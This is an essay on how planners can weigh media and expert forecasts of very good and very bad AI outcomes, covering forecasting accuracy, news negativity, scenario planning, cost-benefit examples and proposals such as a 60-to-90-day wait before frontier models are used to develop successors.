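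Tetlock says in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident. He says the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Because she lost, the first group's forecast had a Brier score of 0.49 and the second group's forecasts had scores of 0.90 to 0.96, where lower is better.

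Bold forecasts are rewarded whether they are optimistic or pessimistic, but according to Tetlock's column, both optimists and pessimists overestimated the likelihood of their scenarios between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy ten-year scenarios, such as a huge rise in share prices or peace in the Middle East, and 15% of those came true. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, and 12% of those came true.

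This result suggests that planners should greatly reduce the probabilities they hear from confident commentators, by roughly similar amounts for very good and very bad outcomes from AI. It doesn't give them a reason to ignore these predictions, because even a 12% chance of something terrible would justify a lot of preparation. But the study's scenarios were about politics and markets, so they may be a poor guide to how much people exaggerate about AI.

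### Whether bad news sells

Journalists have long believed that bad news attracts readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, using records from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording.

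The filtered data contained 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown about 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the number of clicks per 10,000 people from 139 to about 142. The difference is small, but an editor who kept the winner of every test would slowly learn to write more negative headlines.

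Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share in public than when they decide what to read alone. So the study supports the idea that bad news sells, but it is weak evidence that frightening stories about AI do. It also tested the wording of headlines rather than the choice of stories, and its subjects were visitors to a site that marketed itself as positive.

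News organisations sometimes have reasons to play down danger. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker recalls a tweet of 31 January 2020 in which Vox asked whether the new coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." BuzzFeed and The Washington Post told readers in headlines to worry more about flu. A week after the tweet, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that it was too soon to reassure anyone. She had told her family to plan for quarantine, but she held back in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials.

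Zucker's explanation is that a journalist who warns of an unlikely disaster loses credibility at once, while the harm from missing one comes later and falls on everyone. This pressure against warning counteracts the attraction of bad news, so nobody can predict from incentives alone which way coverage of a new danger will lean.

### Hope and fear in coverage of AI

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz had people rate the tone of passages about AI from 30 years of The New York Times. The passages were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI grew in the later years, but so did hopes for health care and education.

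Much of the optimism may come from companies. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British coverage of AI and found that nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the journalists' sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks. But *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 24,827 articles published between 2018 and late 2023 and found that their tone was mostly neutral to positive. Business stories were the most positive, while stories about regulation and security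 were neutral to negative.

These results don't fit the complaint that the press presents AI only as a threat, but they also don't show that very good outcomes get enough attention. A study of tone would count an enthusiastic article about a new AI office assistant as positive, even though readers would learn about an ordinary product and nothing about the chance that AI will end most diseases. Coverage could be mostly positive and still include more discussion of extinction than of the best outcomes AI might achieve.

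News reports about surveys can overemphasize bad outcomes even when the survey asked about good ones too. In January 2024, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines were based on the 2023 ESPAI survey, in which about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The 5% figure was the median of a wide spread of answers, but the headlines made it sound like a consensus.

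Scientific American criticised the survey as alarmist, but its article, like the headlines, left out the answers about good outcomes. Someone who read both would not have learned that the survey included questions about good outcomes.

### Two reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on its predecessor. Bloomberg described similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic. Many commentators concluded that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) had stopped producing large improvements.

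The reporting on Orion was largely right. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its gains were modest. But the conclusion was wrong, because companies had found another way to improve their models, by training them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved about 25% of the problems on the FrontierMath test, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

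The same thing happened after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company had set very high expectations, and many users were disappointed. Within a week, The New Yorker had published an essay about what would happen if AI didn't get much better. About 13 months later, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Frequent releases help explain the disappointment with GPT-5. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a company that releases a model every seven months doubles that length with each release, while one that releases a model every month increases it by only about 10% each time, even though both progress at the same rate. OpenAI had released several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people compared GPT-5 with systems only a few months old.

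In both cases, commentators treated one disappointing product as evidence about the whole field, much as the editorial writer did with Langley's crash in 1903. But two episodes are too few to show that reports of a slowdown are always wrong, and a real slowdown would produce similar headlines.

### The scenario that moved share prices

An imagined account of AI's effects caused more alarm than either report of a slowdown. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which powerful AI leads to spending cuts and a severe recession. *Nobody Knows Anything* (Thompson, 2026) describes how shares in many of the companies that Citrini named fell sharply the next day. DoorDash lost 6.6%, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. IBM fell 13% in its worst day since 2000.

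Thompson thinks a piece of fiction could move markets because stories fill the gap when reliable information is scarce. He points to a Stanford paper reporting a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development. Other economists criticised its methods, and another group found little evidence that AI had affected unemployment.

The scenario is set in 2028, so nobody can say yet whether it was wrong. The fall in share prices shows that many investors changed their minds within a day, although the article contained no new facts about what AI could do. The fall is not evidence that the scenario was right. Market prices on days like that one may be a poor guide to what well-informed people expect.

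### A journalist's change of mind

Dylan Matthews, who used to write for Vox, has described how conventional wisdom misled him. In 2015 he attended an effective altruism conference where many people were mostly worried about AI. He wrote an article warning that a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that he had obviously been wrong.

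In 2015 he doubted the worry partly because so few people shared it. If AI were so important, he thought, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. He also admits he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but the idea of a machine that could outsmart people seemed frivolous.

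His first reason is a natural one for a busy planner, and often sensible. It fails when every institution is waiting for another to move first, because their silence then adds no information. If ten insurers ignore a risk after investigating it separately, their agreement is strong evidence, but it counts for very little if each ignores the risk because the other nine do.

Matthews now trusts the people he met in 2015 much more, including on predictions that sound wild. This is reasonable for forecasts of AI's capabilities, where their record is good. He remains extremely sceptical that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and he notes that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, got a great deal wrong. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety, so he has some interest in the conclusion. The people he trusts also disagree about how dangerous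 AI is, so their success at predicting its importance doesn't show how good or bad the results will be.

### Doing the opposite

The two most famous press blunders suggest a problem with treating such mistakes as a reason to bet against the press. The New York Times was following the common view in 1903, but Stoll was attacking one in 1995, when he complained of "Internet hucksters" and called the online world "trendy and oversold". A reader who wanted to go against the excitement about the internet would have agreed with him.

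Some investors treat magazine covers as a signal to do the opposite of what they suggest. Arnold, Earl and North collected 20 years of headlines about companies from Business Week, Fortune and Forbes for *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?* (2007). Flattering stories tended to come at the end of a period of unusually good company performance, and critical stories at the end of an unusually bad one. The good performance generally ended, but that does not mean bad performance followed. Magazines write about companies after an extreme run, and extreme runs usually fade whether or not anyone writes about them.

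A 2016 study by two Citigroup analysts gives more support to contrarians. They chose 44 covers of The Economist that were strongly optimistic or pessimistic and found that, a year later, investors would have done better to bet against the cover in 68% of cases. However, the analysts already knew how the markets had moved when they chose the covers, so the figure needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

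Assuming the opposite of what a source predicts helps with yes-or-no questions only if the source is reliably worse than chance. If a pundit is right half the time, the opposite of his predictions will be right just as often. Hamilton's students found that only four of the 26 people they studied did significantly worse than a coin flip, and the study covered a single election year that went badly for one party.

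Tetlock's figures for rosy and bleak scenarios seem to support contrarianism better, because those forecasts were so often wrong. The table shows the average Brier scores for different ways of using the forecasts, assuming that every optimist gave a probability of exactly 65% and every pessimist 70%.

| How a listener uses the forecasts | Score on rosy scenarios | Score on bleak scenarios |
|---|---|---|
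| Believes them (65% and 70%) | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Answers 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reverses them (35% and 30%) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Uses how often such scenarios came true (15% and 12%) | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Reversing the forecasts would have been much better than believing them, but only because it happened to give lower probabilities to events that rarely occur. If a careful forecaster had given these scenarios 10%, reversing that forecast would have produced 90% and a terrible score. The best approach was to use the rate at which such events happen, but this requires a set of similar past cases, which planners don't have for superintelligence.

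Reversing a commentator's prediction is even less helpful when there are more than two possible outcomes. If he predicts that AI will bring abundance and a planner decides he is wrong, she still has to choose between an ordinary future and a catastrophe. Someone who disbelieved Tetlock's optimists and sided with his pessimists would have gone from scenarios that came true 15% of the time to ones that came true 12% of the time.

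Even an unreliable headline can be weak evidence for what it reports. Suppose newspapers report a stall in AI progress in 60% of the years when one occurs and in 50% of the years when none does. A planner who starts with a 20% probability that progress has stalled should raise it to about 23% after seeing the headline. It would be a mistake for her to lower her estimate because the newspapers are unreliable.

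The facts in a news story are often more useful than its prediction. In November 2024 a careful reader could have learned that one method of improving AI was giving smaller returns, which was true and useful, without accepting that progress was over. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) argue that beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good news outlet, such as The Economist, more expertise does not improve political and economic forecasts. They also note that The Economist's preview of 2011 missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden.

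## How planners can prepare for both extremes

Planners who can't get reliable odds for either extreme still have to decide what to prepare for. The best use of their effort depends on how likely each outcome is, how large it would be, and how much preparation would change the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, notes that officials who are told an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Preparation can also help without changing the odds, by limiting the damage from a bad event or bringing the benefits of a good one to people sooner.

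Suppose a health ministry has $100 million to prepare for one of two events. The first is a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, caused by a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help. The second is an AI-designed vaccine that would save 10 million lives in its first decade.

| | Pandemic | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 4% |
| Lives at stake | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of those lives that $100 million of preparation would save | 2% | 10% |
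| Expected lives saved by preparing | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Preparing for the vaccine saves twice as many lives as preparing for the pandemic, even though the pandemic is two and a half times as likely. This may be because hospitals already have plans for pandemics, while nobody has planned the vaccine factories. The first $100 million should therefore go to the vaccine. If a second $100 million spent on the vaccine would save only another 3% of the lives at stake, or 12,000 in expectation, the ministry should spend it on preparing for the pandemic instead.

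The ministry has to guess the shares in the third row, but it can probably guess them more accurately than the probabilities. Engineers know roughly how long a vaccine factory takes to build, but nobody knows when AI will design the vaccine. Extinction is different because no preparation helps afterwards, so the only useful work is lowering its probability.

### What scenario exercises prepare for

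Governments often use scenarios to find out which preparations would help. Officials check how a policy would do in several imagined futures, without first agreeing on how likely those futures are.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They range from one with slower progress and less disruption than people expect, to one where AI takes off and has substantial effects on the economy, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office asks policymakers to use the scenarios to look for opportunities as well as risks.

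The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, built its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", including what the most advanced models will be able to do, who will own them, how safe they will be and how people will use them. Considering ownership, safety and use as well as capability is useful because the same capability can lead to a very good or a very bad result.

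The British scenarios stop in 2030, too soon to include most of the very good outcomes, such as the cures that Amodei expects by about 2036. Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The office developed its first set in 2023 and published it in 2025, then replaced it in June 2026 because AI and world politics had changed so much.

The economist Anton Korinek described three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In one, AI affects the economy much as earlier technologies did. In the other two, it learns to do everything people can do, within 20 years or within five. Output then grows much faster, but wages eventually collapse because machines do the work more cheaply. The same future can therefore be very good for the owners of machines and very bad for everyone else, unless governments have arranged to share the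 income.

Central bankers have been more cautious. Barr's two scenarios for the Federal Reserve contrast incremental progress with transformative change. Wynne and Derr's chart for the Dallas Fed includes both the end of scarcity and extinction, but a government can't use a line showing output per person to decide what to build or which laws to change.

RAND's review recommends that planners spend less time debating exact probabilities and choose scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially ones nobody has properly prepared for. Its examples are a conflict over Taiwan and an attack like the one on 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events even when they think they are unlikely.

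A very good outcome could pass the same test. A cheap drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease would strain a health service without enough scanners or nurses to find and treat millions of patients. But someone who plans for wars and terrorism may not think of it, because a cure isn't something people fear. RAND's review adds that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is true of spare hospital beds, but a cyber-defence unit wouldn't help get the Alzheimer's drug to patients.

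### Pricing disasters, and pricing delay

Scenarios are more useful for dividing a budget if someone attaches numbers to them. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to do this for catastrophes, based on how American insurers prepare for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The imagined bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and spread radioactive caesium, and the programme specified the wind speed. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

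For AI, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios of this kind. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost, and officials would combine the estimates. The teams would then repeat the process to identify and price more disasters that nobody had imagined before.

In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss is the number of disasters expected in a period multiplied by their average cost. If a kind of disaster happens on average once every 50 years and costs $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. This calculation can reassure people as well as alarm them, because a frightening scenario may turn out to require many unlikely steps in a row.

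Keeping the teams separate is sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it convincing. Detail helps underwriters estimate the cost, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely. The chance of a bomb on that corner on that Tuesday was practically zero, so underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks.

*Dark Speculation* mentions that AI could speed up drug discovery, but its model covers only losses. A version for benefits might start with a drug, designed by AI in 2031, that stops Alzheimer's disease in people who take it before symptoms appear. A health ministry would have to say who needs a brain scan, how many scanners it has, who will pay, and how long most patients will wait.

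Suppose the ministry answers that patients will wait 30 months after regulators approve the drug, that preparation would cut the wait to 12 months, and that 10,000 people die for each month of delay. Preparation would then save 180,000 lives if the drug arrives. If the drug has a 5% chance of arriving, the expected saving is 9,000 lives, worth $90 billion at the US government's value of $10 million a life. The ministry should count only the lives saved by shortening the wait, because the drug would eventually save the rest whether anyone prepares or not.

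Planners would have more trouble finding people to estimate the probability of very good outcomes than of disasters. Insurers have a reason to estimate carefully because underestimating a disaster may bankrupt them, but an official loses nothing by underestimating the chance of a cure. Drug companies and their investors do bet on future treatments, but they count only what they expect to sell. A government could give itself a reason to estimate carefully by promising in advance to buy a treatment that meets a stated standard, because it would then have to budget for the chance of paying.

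### Benefits that need preparation

Faster research needs more laboratory capacity. As AI makes it easier to come up with promising hypotheses, the bottleneck is likely to move to later stages, such as testing.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number of promising new ones from 100 to 150 a year. After four years, the laboratory has a backlog of 200 hypotheses, which would take two years to test. A better model that suggests 300 a year would only lengthen the queue, unless it also helped scientists choose which to test. More robots and technicians would produce more results straight away.

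Treatments that do well in the laboratory then need clinical trials, which depend on patients, hospitals and regulators. Preparation can speed up these trials. Britain's RECOVERY trial took about 100 days in 2020 to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduces deaths from COVID-19. It was that fast partly because it could recruit patients throughout the National Health Service. A country without such a system would have trouble creating one in the month a promising drug appears.

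Laws also take time to change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If AI advances as fast as he expects, a legislature that waits for the first cures before reforming its clinical trial rules will delay later cures.

Rules for sharing gains from AI are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise early to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of one day making $1 trillion a year. Promising to give away 20% of that has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, but once the company is making $1 trillion, the same promise costs $200 billion a year. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that rich could afford to fight it in court for decades.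 Taxes are more reliable if the company and its profits stay in the country.

### Policies that help with both extremes

Monitoring AI is useful whether it turns out well or badly, because officials need to know what it can do before they can prepare for a new weapon or a new drug. RAND's review argues that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. It recommends that governments continuously track several indicators, such as how long a task AI can finish alone and how much it helps researchers.

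Committing in stages can make preparation much cheaper. Suppose a network of trial sites costs $10 million to plan and $200 million to build, and the country has a 10% chance of needing it this decade. Doing everything now costs $210 million. Planning now and building only if the need appears costs $30 million on average. But if construction takes two years, the ministry needs a warning sign at least two years before the drugs appear, or patients will have to wait longer for them.

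Such warning signs work best if governments choose them in advance. RAND's examples are AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who expect slow progress would have to reconsider. The review proposes basing safety rules on what AI can do and employment policy on what happens to jobs, while continuing to spend on innovation in any case. That approach fits the record of forecasts since 2022, in which AI's abilities advanced much faster than its effects on work.

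Only AI companies can measure how much of their research AI does, and according to RAND's review, they will probably be reluctant to share the figure because of competition and possible regulation. A government that uses this figure to decide when to act would need inspectors inside the companies.

Governments can also develop ways to slow AI down before they decide whether to use them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for international tools to do this, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They complained that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Altman has discussed such tools with the White House as an option for later.

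A government that already has a working way to slow or stop AI development can let useful research continue, while one without it may have to choose between doing nothing and a hasty ban. But having it would somewhat favor avoiding very bad outcomes over reaching very good ones, because officials will probably use it more often than if they had to build it first, and some of those uses will be mistakes.

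### The 60-to-90-day wait

Other policies reduce the danger by delaying the benefits. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for companies that train a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. They could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period, and companies could use the model for safety work in the meantime, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

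Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding or control. The delay would also give researchers more time to test models and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Hospitals and drug companies could still use the new model, so patients would miss out only on benefits that later models would have brought sooner.

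The effect would be modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that superintelligence (ASI) would not be delayed longer because companies would carry on research with their previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two", but this proposal alone would gain less. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

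About 21 million people, or 0.27% of the world's population, die every 126 days. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by 126 days is worthwhile for people now alive only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.27 percentage points.

If the risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the delay lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, well above what is needed to justify it. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the delay lowers it by about 0.07 points, which is too little. But superintelligence could not save everyone immediately, because treatments need trials and factories. If it prevented only a fifth of deaths at first, the delay would be worthwhile even with the slower safety research.

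*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He objects to the whole plan, which also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He argues that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb these fixed costs, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a $5 million assessment would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

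The objection is much stronger against the assessments than against the waiting period, which would delay only companies whose new models are significantly more capable, and so would slow the leaders most. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. He would also exempt smaller companies from the law. But if the law defines "frontier" by a fixed level of ability, start-ups will reach that level within a few years. Exempting small models also has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and modify.

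Sacks had raised a different objection in September, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman that their companies lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat. It delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and is trying a 14-day version of the wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days if companies kept to it.

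Sacks is right that companies can show they are serious by acting first. But a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and Amodei argues that even one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. A law would solve this among American companies but not with China, which Sacks thinks is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei would rely on export controls to keep China behind, while Lifland wants a longer wait and an international slowdown.

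The agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the first 60 days. An extension to two years might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also delay cures because one official is too cautious. Legislators could reduce that danger by specifying which tests a model must fail before the agency can extend the wait, and by making each extension expire after 90 days unless the agency publishes new evidence.
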